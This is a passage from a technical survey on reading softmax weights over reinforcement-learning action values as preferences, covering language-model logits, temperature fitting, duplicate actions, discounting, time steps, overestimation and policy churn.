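In the last row of the table at the start of this section, the reference policy reverses the order of A and B. B is worth 1 less than A, but the reference policy takes B eight times as often as A, and the trained policy takes B on 74% of visits. To recover the values, the researcher has to divide each of the trained policy's probabilities by the reference probability and take the logarithm. This gives 0.92 for A, −0.08 for B and −2.08 for C, so B and C are 1 and 3 below A, which matches the differences in their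 values. Multiplied by T, each number equals Q(s,a) − V(s), a soft version of the advantage, where V(s) is T ln Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(s,a)/T).

### Language-model probabilities as action values

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This calculation has the same form as the formula for softmax weights. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue that the logits are soft action values, where the state is the text so far and an action adds a token.

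They prove, under mild assumptions, that any language model's logits are the optimal soft action values for some reward function. This claim is weaker than it may seem because the proof constructs the reward function from the logits, so even a network with random parameters has a matching reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about people. An analyst can always fit someone's choices perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability, but the model may fail to predict what the person would do if the environment changed.

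To infer a token's value from its logit, a researcher has to remove an arbitrary constant in each state, which doesn't affect the probabilities, and the contribution of the reference model. In the equations of Rafailov and colleagues, the soft action value of a token includes T times the logarithm of its reference probability, π_ref, so a token can have a high logit simply because it was common in the reference model's output. Normalising the logits into probabilities, π, removes the constant, and subtracting T ln π_ref from T ln π removes the reference term.

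The remainder is the token's soft advantage only if training has found the best policy for the reward. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns that a model that scores text may not meet this condition. This is consistent with the theorem about logits, because that theorem allows the reward to be chosen afterwards to fit the model. When the condition holds, the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer add up to the answer's reward divided by T, minus a constant for the prompt, so a researcher can compare two complete answers to the same prompt. The paper adds that judging a complete answer doesn't by itself determine how to divide the credit among its tokens.

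The evidence that trained models behave this way is small in scale. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, to summarise Reddit posts using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They then inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the erroneous tokens. They describe this as a qualitative observation that needs larger studies.

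In another experiment, searching for high-probability summaries by keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-preferred ones by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse. The gain fits the view that the model's probabilities encode reward, but it could also arise if probable summaries were better written.

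A token with a negative log-ratio is worth less than the soft state value, but it can still lead to a good answer. The average log-ratio over tokens sampled from the reference is negative unless the two models agree, because it equals minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the three-action example, the average is 0.1 × 0.92 − 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 2.08, or about −0.18.

Two other papers distinguish value from probability. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) defines a token's soft value as the average exponentiated reward when the unmodified base model completes the text after that token. This value can be high for a rare token and low for a common one. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model learns to write out a path through a network of points, with a reward for reaching the target and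 a penalty for each step between unconnected points. Q-learning trains the model's logits to approximate action values. This training objective justifies reading the logits as values, so the justification does not automatically extend to arbitrary logits.

### Two reasons why choices can follow a softmax

The same choice probabilities can come from a person who always picks her best option or from a soft agent, which deliberately randomises. In the random utility model, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces to McFadden's work in 1973, the person's choices look random only because the analyst cannot see one term in each option's utility. Her choice probabilities follow a softmax if these hidden terms vary independently and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right. A soft agent has no hidden terms and draws its actions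 at random because its goal includes entropy.

The two models differ in how much C is worth when the chooser picks it. With values of 10, 9 and 7 and T = 1, the person in the random utility model picks C 3.5% of the time. On those occasions, C's hidden term averages 3.35, which brings its average total to 10.35. A and B also average 10.35 when she picks them, so picking C is not a mistake, and forcing her to take A every time would lower her average from 10.35 to 10. For the soft agent, C is worth only 7 even when picked. Forcing it to take A every time would raise its average value, excluding the entropy bonus for the current choice, from 9.64 to 10.

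An analyst who accepts the random utility model can therefore infer average differences in value, relative to the spread of the hidden terms, but cannot conclude that someone who picked C acted against her own preferences. An analyst who knows that the agent randomises deliberately can say that it gave up 3 units of value for variety by picking C. If every circumstance, including the hidden ones, were repeated, the person in the random utility model would make the same choice again, while the soft agent might not.

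The survey shows that both models give exactly the same choice probabilities and soft action values, so choice frequencies alone cannot settle which model is right. It expresses doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, and mentions another possibility, from Matejka and McKay, that learning about the options takes effort and the entropy term measures that effort. If the agent is software, one can usually check the code to see whether it samples its actions.

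A greedy agent doesn't sample its actions, and if the researcher reads the same values as the agent, no hidden terms affect its choices. If the researcher has only an approximation of those values, such as a copy of the network from earlier in training, some of the agent's choices will look like errors. A temperature fitted to those choices then measures the researcher's approximation error, not any randomness in the agent.

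### Fitting the temperature to choices

If the researcher knows the action values and has a record of choices, she can estimate the temperature by maximum likelihood, which means finding the T that makes the recorded choices most probable. It is easier to work with the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. The logarithm of the likelihood is

Σ [β Q(s, chosen action) − ln Σ exp(β Q(s,b))],

where the outer sum runs over the recorded choices and the inner one over the actions available each time. As Reverdy and Leonard (2015), in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, explain, this is a standard problem with a curve that has at most one peak, provided that the values of the available actions differ. If they were always equal, every temperature would predict the same choices and the data couldn't distinguish between them.

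At the peak, the average value of the chosen actions equals the average the softmax predicts. The table applies this to two agents that each made a hundred visits to the state with values 10, 9 and 7.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, observed | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| First agent, predicted at the fitted T of 1.63 | 59 | 32 | 9 |
| Second agent, observed | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Second agent, predicted at the fitted T of 1.08 | 69 | 27 | 4 |

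The method returns a temperature for both agents, but only the first behaves like a softmax agent. The second agent's choice frequencies match those of an epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon at 0.3, and the softmax predicts B almost three times as often as the agent chooses it. The fitted temperature alone doesn't show this mismatch, but comparing the predicted and observed frequencies for each action does.

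Another check is to fit T in some states and use it to predict choices in others. At T = 1.08, the second agent should take the best action in the state with values 4, 3.9 and 3.7 about 37% of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent would still take it 80% of the time. Testing the fitting procedure on simulated choices with a known temperature, as Helzner does, also shows whether the procedure can recover that temperature from a realistic amount of data.

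For a greedy agent, the fitted temperature tends to zero. Suppose the agent took A on all 100 recorded visits. The probability of this record is 0.705 to the power of 100, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, at T = 1. It rises to about 0.000003 at T = 0.5 and 0.995 at T = 0.1, and keeps approaching 1 as T falls further, so no positive temperature fits best. Helzner notes that this happens whenever every recorded choice has the highest available value. A Bayesian analysis avoids the problem by starting from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each temperature is before the data are considered. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior, because the choices show only that T is small.

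A fitted temperature near zero makes the weights match a greedy agent's behaviour, but the weights are then 1 for the best action and 0 for the others, so they no longer show how much the action values differ. An epsilon-greedy agent's record can also give a fitted temperature near zero by chance. With epsilon at 0.01, about half of all records of 100 visits to the three-action state contain only A.

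The temperature T may also change while the agent is learning. Reverdy and Leonard show how to fit a schedule in which T falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the time of the decision. Only one constant has to be estimated. If the temperature falls this way, a single value fitted to all the agent's choices would be too low for the early ones and too high for the late ones.

With people, the researcher usually has to estimate the values too. In Helzner's simulations, the choices determined the sensitivity parameter, 1/T, fairly precisely but did little to separate the chooser's beliefs from her utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other.

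A language model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, can be mistaken for T, which describes how consistently the model chooses between options such as two gambles described in a prompt. Helzner varied the sampling temperature of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two decision tasks, one about insurance claims and one about drawing from urns. The fitted sensitivity changed with the sampling temperature in a structured way in two of the four combinations of model and task, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. A researcher therefore can't substitute the sampling temperature for the fitted T.

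### Luce's axiom and duplicate options

Softmax weights add up to one, so adding an action to the list lowers the weight of every action already on it, but the ratio between any two of those weights stays the same. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this property as an axiom about choice in 1959: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. The axiom implies that each option can be assigned a positive number so that the probability of choosing it is its number divided by the sum of the numbers for all the options on the list. Setting each number to exp(Q(s,a)/T) gives the softmax.

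In the three-action example, A's weight is 2.7 times B's. If C becomes unavailable, the weights of A and B rise to 0.731 and 0.269, and the ratio is still 2.7. If the designer instead adds ten more actions worth 7 each, A's weight falls from 0.705 to 0.522, although none of the new actions is worth taking. A network often outputs values for actions that the agent cannot take in the current state, and leaving them in the sum also lowers the weights of the available actions.

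*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known problem with the axiom, citing a 1960 article by the economist Gérard Debreu. Duplicates of an existing option have an undue influence on the probabilities. In the paper's example, a person can walk round an obstacle on the left or the right and likes both paths equally. The softmax predicts that she goes left half the time. If there are three almost identical paths on the right, the predicted probability of going left falls to a quarter, even though the left path is just as attractive as before.

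Suppose a second button does exactly what A does. The action values are now 10, 10, 9 and 7, and the weights at T = 1 are 0.414, 0.414, 0.152 and 0.021. The original values haven't changed, and the log-odds of A over B are still 1, but A's weight has fallen from 0.705 to 0.414, which looks like a much weaker preference. The two copies together have a weight of 0.827, which looks like a stronger preference for what A does.

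Whether the new weights are wrong depends on why the choices follow a softmax. In the random utility model, a true duplicate has the same hidden term as the original, so the terms are no longer independent and the formula no longer applies. A person who chose A 70.5% of the time would still press one of the two A buttons 70.5% of the time. A soft agent, however, would press one of them 82.7% of the time, because its entropy bonus counts each button as a separate action. Its soft state value would also rise from 10.35 to 10.88, which makes earlier actions that lead to this state more valuable. For a greedy agent, adding the button changes only the weights the researcher calculates.

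With a reference policy, if the reference splits A's old probability between the two buttons, the agent does what A does exactly as often as before. If the reference assigns additional probability to the new button, the agent does it more often.

### Correcting for duplicates

The simplest remedy is to report log-odds for pairs of actions, which don't depend on the rest of the list. The cost is that there is no longer a single number per action. With 18 actions there are 153 pairs, although the log-odds of each action against one fixed action contain all the information. The choice of pair matters as well. Many researchers compare the best action with the second best, and when the best action has a duplicate, the second best is the duplicate. The log-odds are then zero, and the agent seems indifferent even if every real alternative is disastrous. (Lin and colleagues' score, the largest weight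 minus the smallest, doesn't escape the problem either and falls from 0.67 to 0.39 in the example.)

Merging equivalent actions before computing the weights deals with this. The two A buttons become one action with a value of 10, and the weights return to 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. But the researcher has to know which actions are equivalent, meaning that they have the same consequences. Checking this requires access to the environment or a model of it, because actions with equal values can still be different, as when going left and going right are equally good. The check may also have to be repeated for each state, since once the ammunition has run out, a button that fires a weapon does the same as a button that does nothing. The learned values of two equivalent actions will usually differ slightly, so the researcher also has to decide whether the merged action gets the higher value or the average.

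Exact merging also fails for options that are similar but not identical, such as three slightly different paths round an obstacle. Bobu and colleagues handle these by dividing each path's exponentiated reward by the sum of its similarities to all the paths on the list, including itself, so a path with more similar alternatives has a larger divisor. They calculate the similarity between two paths from features such as length and distance from an obstacle, and it decreases as those features get further apart.

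In the button example, suppose the two copies of A have a similarity of 1 and every other pair has a similarity of 0. Each copy's exponentiated value is divided by 2, so each copy gets a weight of 0.353, and B and C keep their original weights of 0.259 and 0.035. If the similarity between the copies were 0.5, the divisor would be 1.5 and their combined weight would be 0.761. This is between the 0.705 that A gets as a single action and the 0.827 that the two copies get when treated as unrelated.

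This correction violates Luce's axiom. Adding the duplicate lowers the log-odds of one copy of A over B from 1 to 0.31, so they no longer equal the difference in value divided by T. A researcher who uses the corrected weights can't recover the action values without knowing the similarities. The similarities depend on which features the researcher chose and on how quickly similarity falls with distance. Bobu and colleagues set that rate automatically from the list of paths but chose the features by hand.

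Eighty people recruited online took part in a test of this idea, and three of them failed an attention check. One group saw a path on the left, an equally long path on the right and a worse path through the obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw two additional paths on the right. The ordinary softmax predicted that the share choosing the left would fall to 23%, and the corrected model predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%. This is clear evidence against the ordinary softmax for this task. It is weaker evidence for the corrected model, because the second group had only 37 people and the drop could be chance or a real effect of the extra paths.

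When the options form a continuum, as with the movements of a robot arm, the researcher has to compute the weights over a sample of them, and different samples can lead to different conclusions. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug and inferred each person's preferences from one demonstration, using several random samples of alternative movements. On a task that involved keeping the mug away from a laptop, the corrected model gave more consistent answers than the ordinary softmax with samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary softmax was more consistent, though they could not tell whether it was also more accurate.

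The correction is appropriate only if the chooser treats similar options as one. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of two models, the corrected one and the ordinary softmax, and found that the model that had generated the choices inferred preferences better. A soft Q-learning agent chooses by an ordinary softmax and is designed to treat every action on the list as separate, so correcting its weights for similarity would make them worse predictions of what it does.

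## What the action values carry into the weights: horizon, time step and error

Even with the right temperature and list of actions, the weights contain only the information in the action values. The gaps between those values depend on how easily the agent can undo a mistake, how heavily it discounts later rewards and how often it decides. Learned values also contain errors, which can be larger than the gaps.

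### Mistakes the agent can undo

An action value measures the expected return when the agent takes one action and then follows its policy. If the agent can correct a wrong move at the next step, that move reduces the return only through the delay, however bad it would be to keep making it.

Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a goal, where it receives its only reward, 1, and the task ends. γ is 0.99. The agent is next to the goal and can step onto it or step away. Stepping onto the goal is worth 1. If the agent steps away, it comes back on the next move and reaches the goal on the one after, so the reward arrives two steps later and is worth 0.99², or about 0.98. The two values differ by about 0.02, so the weights at T = 1 are 0.505 and 0.495.

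A greedy agent steps onto the goal every time, even though these weights look like indifference, and an agent that always stepped away would never get the reward. If stepping away meant falling into a pit that ended the task, its value would be 0 and the weight of stepping onto the goal would be 0.731, even though the reward at the goal would be the same. A small gap therefore means that a single mistake barely lowers the agent's return, which can be true even when the goal is its only source of reward.

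In the cake example, eating once has a value of −0.1, and eating at every opportunity has a value of about −0.18. Bellemare and colleagues propose a learning rule that stores the second value instead of the first. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, their rule assumes that the agent repeats the action, whereas Q-learning assumes that it switches to the best one. The value of abstaining stays at 0, but its weight at T = 1 rises from 0.525 to 0.545 because the value of eating is lower.

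They prove that the new rule keeps the best actions best, so a greedy agent with exact values abstains either way. The larger gap is meant to make it less likely that a small error gives the wrong action the highest value. But it also means that two agents with the same optimal behaviour can have different weights because their designers chose different learning rules. Some rules in the wider family the paper describes preserve the best action but don't guarantee that the other actions' values ever settle. The weights of an agent trained with such a rule could keep changing after its behaviour had stopped changing.

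### The discount factor

Further from the goal, a detour still delays the reward by two steps, but the reward is more heavily discounted. The gap in action value is γ^d × (1 − γ²), where d is the number of steps from the agent's position to the square next to the goal.

| Discount factor | Gap next to the goal | Weight at T = 1 | Gap 50 steps further back | Weight at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
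| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.547 | 0.001 | 0.5002 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.505 | 0.012 | 0.503 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.5005 | 0.002 | 0.5005 |

Agents with γ at 0.9 and 0.999 take the same path but have different gaps between action values. At 0.9, the gap next to the goal is almost 200 times the gap 50 steps further back, so no single temperature makes both easy to see. At 0.999, the gaps are nearly equal but tiny.

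Uneven gaps also seem to make learning harder. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) trained agents on a row of 50 states where moving left was always best, whatever the discount factor. Agents that stored a separate value for every state and action learned well at all discount factors. But when neighbouring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, low discount factors led to poor policies.

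Multiplying the rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger, produced no significant improvement. The authors concluded that the problem was the difference in gap size between states, rather than the gaps' small size. As support, they showed that low discount factors worked much better with a method that evens out the gaps by storing roughly the logarithm of each action value.

That method makes the log-odds measure the ratio of two values, so a researcher who wants differences in reward has to undo the logarithm first. In the detour example, stepping away is worth γ² times as much as going forward at every distance. With γ at 0.9, the logarithms of the two values therefore differ by 0.21, and the weights at T = 1 stay at 0.552 and 0.448. This calculation ignores a small constant that the method adds before taking the logarithm.

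The discount factor can also reverse a preference. Suppose action X gives a reward of 1 immediately, and Y gives a reward of 3 after 20 steps. With γ at 0.99, Y is worth 2.45 and has a weight of 0.81. With γ at 0.9, Y is worth 0.36 and has a weight of 0.35. The preference reverses at a γ of about 0.947.

Van Seijen and colleagues point out that designers often care about the total undiscounted score and choose the discount factor γ to make training work. In one of their tasks, the best policy under a high γ heads first for an object with a large reward and runs out of time before reaching one with a small reward. Under a low γ, the best policy collects the small reward first and gets both. Someone who inferred from the second agent's weights that it preferred the small-reward object would be mistaking an effect of γ for a preference between the objects.

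### The policy that the values assume

Q-learning estimates action values for greedy behaviour from the next step on, but a related method, Expected Sarsa, can estimate them for any policy. It replaces the highest next-action value in the target with an average of the next actions' values, weighted by their probabilities under the chosen policy. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) note in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Q-learning is the special case in which this policy is greedy.

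The two methods can rank actions differently. Suppose a path along a cliff edge reaches a reward of 1 on the tenth step, and a safe path reaches it on the fourteenth. With γ at 0.99, the edge path is worth 0.914 and the safe path 0.878 to an agent that never slips. Now suppose the agent's current policy includes random exploration, which gives it a 2.5% chance of falling from the edge path at each of the nine steps after the first. A fall ends the task with no reward. The edge path is then worth 0.727, so the safe path is better by 0.15.

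Q-learning would favour the edge path even while the agent was falling off it, because it values actions as if the agent had stopped exploring. Expected Sarsa, applied to the current policy, would favour the safe path. If the designer later reduced exploration, the Expected Sarsa values would change and could reverse the ranking, even though the cliff had not changed.

### How often the agent decides

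Robots and many video games run in nearly continuous time, and the designer decides how often the agent chooses an action. When the agent chooses more often, each action lasts for less time, which shrinks the gaps between the action values.

Let h be the time between decisions. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, keep the task the same as h changes by scaling the rewards and the discount factor. An action that earns reward at a rate r(s,a) earns r(s,a)h in one step, and the discount per step is γ^h, where γ is now the discount per unit of time. If the agent takes action a for one step and then follows its policy,

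Q(s,a) = r(s,a)h + γ^h V(s′).

In a short step, the state changes only slightly. If action a changes it at a rate F(s,a), the new state s′ is about s + F(s,a)h. Let V′(s) be the slope of the state value, meaning how fast it changes as the state changes. Then V(s′) is about V(s) + V′(s)F(s,a)h, and γ^h is about 1 + h ln γ. Multiplying these out and ignoring terms in h² gives

Q(s,a) ≈ V(s) + h[r(s,a) + V′(s)F(s,a) + V(s) ln γ].

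V(s) and V(s) ln γ are the same for every action, so they cancel when we subtract one action value from another:

Q(s,A) − Q(s,B) ≈ h[r(s,A) − r(s,B) + V′(s)(F(s,A) − F(s,B))].

Nothing in the brackets depends on h, so halving the time step halves the gap. As h approaches zero, every action value approaches the state value. Leemon Baird made this argument informally in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues prove it for environments where the state value changes smoothly. (The smoothness matters. If another hundredth of a second takes a car over a cliff, the state value drops suddenly and the gap stays large.)

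The table shows a state with two actions whose values differ by 1 when the agent decides once per second. This difference is assumed to shrink in exact proportion to the time step.

| Time between decisions | Gap | Weight of the better action at T = 1 | Gap divided by the time step | Weight after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.1 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.731 |
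| 0.01 seconds | 0.01 | 0.5025 | 1 | 0.731 |

Holding a wrong action for one second reduces the return by about the same amount in all three cases. In the last case, the agent would have to choose that action 100 times in a row to hold it that long, and each action value reflects the loss from only one of those choices.

In *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, Park, Kim and Kim (2021) report that standard control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator have time steps ranging from 0.008 to 0.05 seconds. Other things being equal, the gaps between action values would be about six times as large at the longest step as at the shortest. Bellemare and colleagues' bicycle simulation uses a time step of 0.01 seconds, and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more, so each decision contributes very little to the result.

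At any positive time step, exact values still rank the actions correctly, and a greedy agent still takes the best one. Park and colleagues' description of the collapse as "eliminating preferences between actions" is therefore literally true only in the limit as the time step goes to zero.

Baird's remedy was to learn a rescaled advantage, (Q(s,a) − V(s))/h, which measures the advantage per unit of time. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as h approaches zero, it approaches a limit that still distinguishes between actions. A softmax of the rescaled advantage at temperature T gives the same weights as a softmax of the action values at temperature Th, so when the values are exact, the remedy only changes the temperature.

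Dividing by h is not enough for learned values, because it also magnifies their errors. If h is 0.01, a gap of 0.01 with an error of 0.05 becomes a gap of 1 with an error of 5. Tallec and colleagues therefore train the network to produce the rescaled advantage directly. One part of the network estimates V(s) and another estimates the advantage per unit of time, which they force to be zero for the policy's action.

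Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn the whole distribution of returns (the total discounted reward the agent collects) for each action. They prove that, in some randomly disturbed environments, the distance between two actions' distributions shrinks only in proportion to the square root of h. If the agent decides 100 times as often, the gap between the average returns falls by a factor of 100, but the distance between the distributions falls by a factor of only 10. A researcher who puts the averages through a softmax may therefore find that the agent looks nearly indifferent, even though it has learned clearly different distributions for the two actions.

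### Values that are too high

The effects described so far would occur even if the agent knew its action values exactly. In practice it has to learn them, and Q-learning tends to overestimate them because its target uses the highest stored value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

Suppose every action in a state is worth 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. With two actions, the higher estimate is 11 three-quarters of the time and 9 otherwise, which averages 10.5. With 18 actions, the highest estimate is almost always 11. Q-learning uses the highest estimate to update the values of the actions that lead to the state, so the overestimate carries over to them.

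Overestimating every action by the same amount doesn't affect the weights, but the overestimate often differs between actions. Suppose action A leads to a state with two actions and B to one with 18, all of them worth 10 as before. With no immediate reward and γ at 0.9, A and B are both worth 9. Their learned values will be about 9.45 and 9.9, which gives B a weight of 0.61 at T = 1. The agent appears to prefer B only because the state after B has more estimates to take the maximum over.

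*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 Atari games tested, by varying amounts. The paper compares the network's estimates with the average discounted rewards that each trained agent collected from the states it visited. The paper's improved algorithm, Double DQN, uses the current network to select the next action and an older copy to evaluate it. This reduces the overestimation but doesn't remove it, because the two networks share many errors. Nagarajan and colleagues train two value functions that supply targets for each other. Across 57 Atari games, their algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47.

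These comparisons test the values of the actions the agent takes, but the weights depend on the gaps between action values. If three actions are worth 10, 9 and 7, estimates of 12, 11 and 9 would fail the test but give exactly the right weights. Estimates of 10, 4 and 9.9 would give badly wrong weights but pass the test, because the greedy agent takes only the first action, whose estimate is correct.

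### Actions the agent rarely tries

In an ordinary value network, each update directly trains only the output for the action the agent took. The value of a rarely tried action is therefore learned from little direct data and depends partly on what the network generalises from other states and actions.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of learning in a small maze of three corridors, where they could compute the exact action values. The agent took a random action on about one step in 1,000. They compared an ordinary network with their dueling network, which estimates the state value separately, so that experience with one action also improves its value estimates for the others. The two learned about equally fast with five actions, but the dueling network did better with 10 or 20. The extra actions did nothing, so an ordinary network had to learn the same value separately for each one.

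*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Its toy problem has a single state and a continuous range of actions from −5 to 5, with rewards peaking at −2 and 2. The agent learned only from recorded actions between −3 and 0 and could not collect more data. Its network overestimated the value of actions outside this range.

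With a temperature of 0.1, the agent nevertheless learned to act near the peak at −2, because its narrow policy seldom sampled the overrated actions. With a temperature of 0.15, the policy was broad enough to sample them during training. The errors compounded, and the agent drifted away from both peaks. The first agent is more worrying for someone reading weights because, although it behaved sensibly, a softmax over the full range of actions could put much of the weight on actions it had never tried and wouldn't take.

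An agent that can collect new data will often try an overrated action and correct its value, but underrated actions are harder to correct because the agent avoids them. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes this problem in a grid world called Four Rooms, using PPO, which learns a policy alongside estimates of state values. PPO changed its policy in response to early, inaccurate estimates, and the new policy avoided the regions where the agent could have gathered data to correct them. The paper's alternative algorithm keeps the policy fixed until the estimates settle. The same can happen with action values, so a low weight may mean only that the agent had bad luck with an action early on.

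### Small gaps and policy churn

Even small errors in the action values matter when the gaps between those values are smaller. In the Seaquest network that Wang and colleagues trained with Double DQN, the average gap was about 0.04, less than 0.3% of the average state value. They warn that a little noise in the updates can reorder the actions and make a nearly greedy policy switch abruptly.

Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.04, and the network's estimate of each value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, or a third of 1% of the state value. The network then ranks the two actions in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

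Lowering the temperature to 0.01 doesn't solve this, because it amplifies the error in the gap along with the gap itself. If the error is one standard deviation in the wrong direction, the better action's weight falls from 0.98 to 0.04.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the highest-valued action changes during training. They trained two different agents, Double DQN and the recurrent agent R2D2, on 15 Atari games with three runs per game. When the stored older copy of the network was exactly one update behind the current one, they compared the two networks' top actions in states sampled from the agent's recent experience.

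A single update changed the top action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. At 10% per update, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its top action a million times in an average state. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the rate was still about 5%. These rates are much higher than specialists expected. In an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, the median estimate was that it would take 1,000 updates to change the top action in 10% of states.

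Experiments ruled out several explanations for churn. Most changes were not swaps between actions known to do the same thing. Churn continued when the training data were fixed, and when actual returns replaced Q-learning's moving targets. It fell sharply when only the network's last, linear layer kept learning. The paper suggests that churn comes from noisy updates to a deep network, where an update from 32 transitions can alter the values of every action in every state.

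Small gaps also contribute to churn. Churn was lower when gaps were larger, and it fell substantially under advantage learning, a rule designed to lower the values of inferior actions, so many of the changes may be between nearly tied actions. If the gap between two actions goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the top action changes, but the original top action's weight at T = 1 falls only from 0.5025 to 0.4975. Churn is a serious problem for claims about which action ranks first and for weights at low temperatures. It is a much smaller problem for claims about large gaps, though the study counted changes in the top action and not the size of the gaps.

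Churn can help an agent explore. Double DQN still learned well on many games when random exploration was switched off after the first 2% of training, apparently because its constantly changing policy provided enough variety. Performance often collapsed when the agent also had to act with a less frequently updated copy of the network.

Later work mainly tries to reduce churn. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, also measure changes in the values themselves, for states and actions outside the current training batch. They argue that these changes compound, because an update alters values elsewhere, which alters the agent's choices and targets, which biases the next update. Penalising changes to the network's outputs on a separate batch reduced churn and improved learning in a range of simulated games and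 control tasks.

Hussing and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the softmax weights from two separate training runs can be. If no action value in a state differs by more than Δ between the runs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their weights is at most 2Δ/T. Their proof also shows that each weight can differ between the runs by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/T). For Δ = 0.05, that factor is 1.11 at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 0.01. High temperatures therefore guarantee agreement between runs, but partly by making all the weights nearly equal.

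The experiments covered 18 simulated control tasks with 10 runs each. Ordinary training produced high returns, but the policies differed greatly between runs. In one task, a simulated cheetah started with a small hop in one run, a walk in another, and a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump in a third. Raising the temperature in states where two value networks disagreed reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude. With a well-chosen setting, learning was slower but the final returns were no lower. These agents choose from continuous actions, so the figures don't carry over directly to DQN, but they suggest that a preference found in one run may be an accident of that run.

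### Checking the values

To check a claim about what a training method tends to produce, the researcher needs several runs with different random seeds. If the claim is about one trained agent, checkpoints saved during its training are more relevant than other runs, which produce different agents.

Averaging over checkpoints reduces the noise from churn. The checkpoints should come from late in training, when performance has levelled off, and be far enough apart that they don't share most of their errors. Averaging the gaps, or equivalently the log-odds at a fixed temperature, is better than averaging the weights. If the gap is 4 at one checkpoint and 0 at another, the average gap is 2, which gives a weight of 0.88 at T = 1, whereas the average of the two weights is 0.74. Reporting the spread as well as the average shows whether the sign of the gap is stable.

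Another option is to train an ensemble of value networks on the same task and not rely on any gap about which they disagree. Hussing and colleagues use the disagreement between two networks in one run as a stand-in for disagreement between runs, and report evidence that the two are correlated. However, networks that learn from the same data can all be wrong about an action that is rare in the data, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors such as overestimation.

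The most direct check is to compare the action values with returns:

1. Save the state of the simulator.
2. Force the agent to take one of the actions, once.
3. Let it continue with the policy that its values assume, and add up the discounted rewards.
4. Repeat this many times for each action, average the returns, and compare the gaps between the averages with the gaps between the stored values.

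For ordinary Q-learning, the policy in the third step is the greedy one. The rewards also have to be the ones used in training. The Double DQN agent that Schaul and colleagues studied learned from clipped rewards, which limit how much a single gain in score can count, so its values are not predictions of the game score. With γ at 0.99, a reward more than about 460 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size, so the runs can usually stop at some point after that.

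This check works well for large gaps, but small gaps require far more runs. Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of 1. Reducing the standard error of the difference between two averages to half the gap takes 8 runs per action for a gap of 1, but 5,000 for a gap of 0.04. With 18 actions, the smaller gap requires 90,000 runs for a single state. Using the same random events for every action can reduce this number considerably, if the simulator allows it.

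If the returns contradict the stored values, the agent is wrong about what its actions lead to. But a greedy agent still acts on the stored values, so they predict what it will do next better than the returns do.

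## What studies have used the weights for, and what they found

Researchers have used softmax weights to find the moments when an agent's choice matters most and to explain why it made a particular move. Studies of cooperation use the raw difference between two action values instead, and one approach in robotics turns each action value into a probability of success. Most of the experiments test whether these measures are useful for some task, which is weaker than showing that they measure a preference.

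### Finding the decisive moments

In their 2017 experiments, Lin and colleagues interfered with an agent only in states where their score, the largest softmax weight minus the smallest at T = 1, reached a chosen threshold. Each time, they tried to make the agent take its lowest-rated action instead of its highest-rated one. They tested various thresholds on five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command) and found that the lowest rate of interference that cut the agent's reward as much as interfering at every step was, on average, a quarter of the steps.

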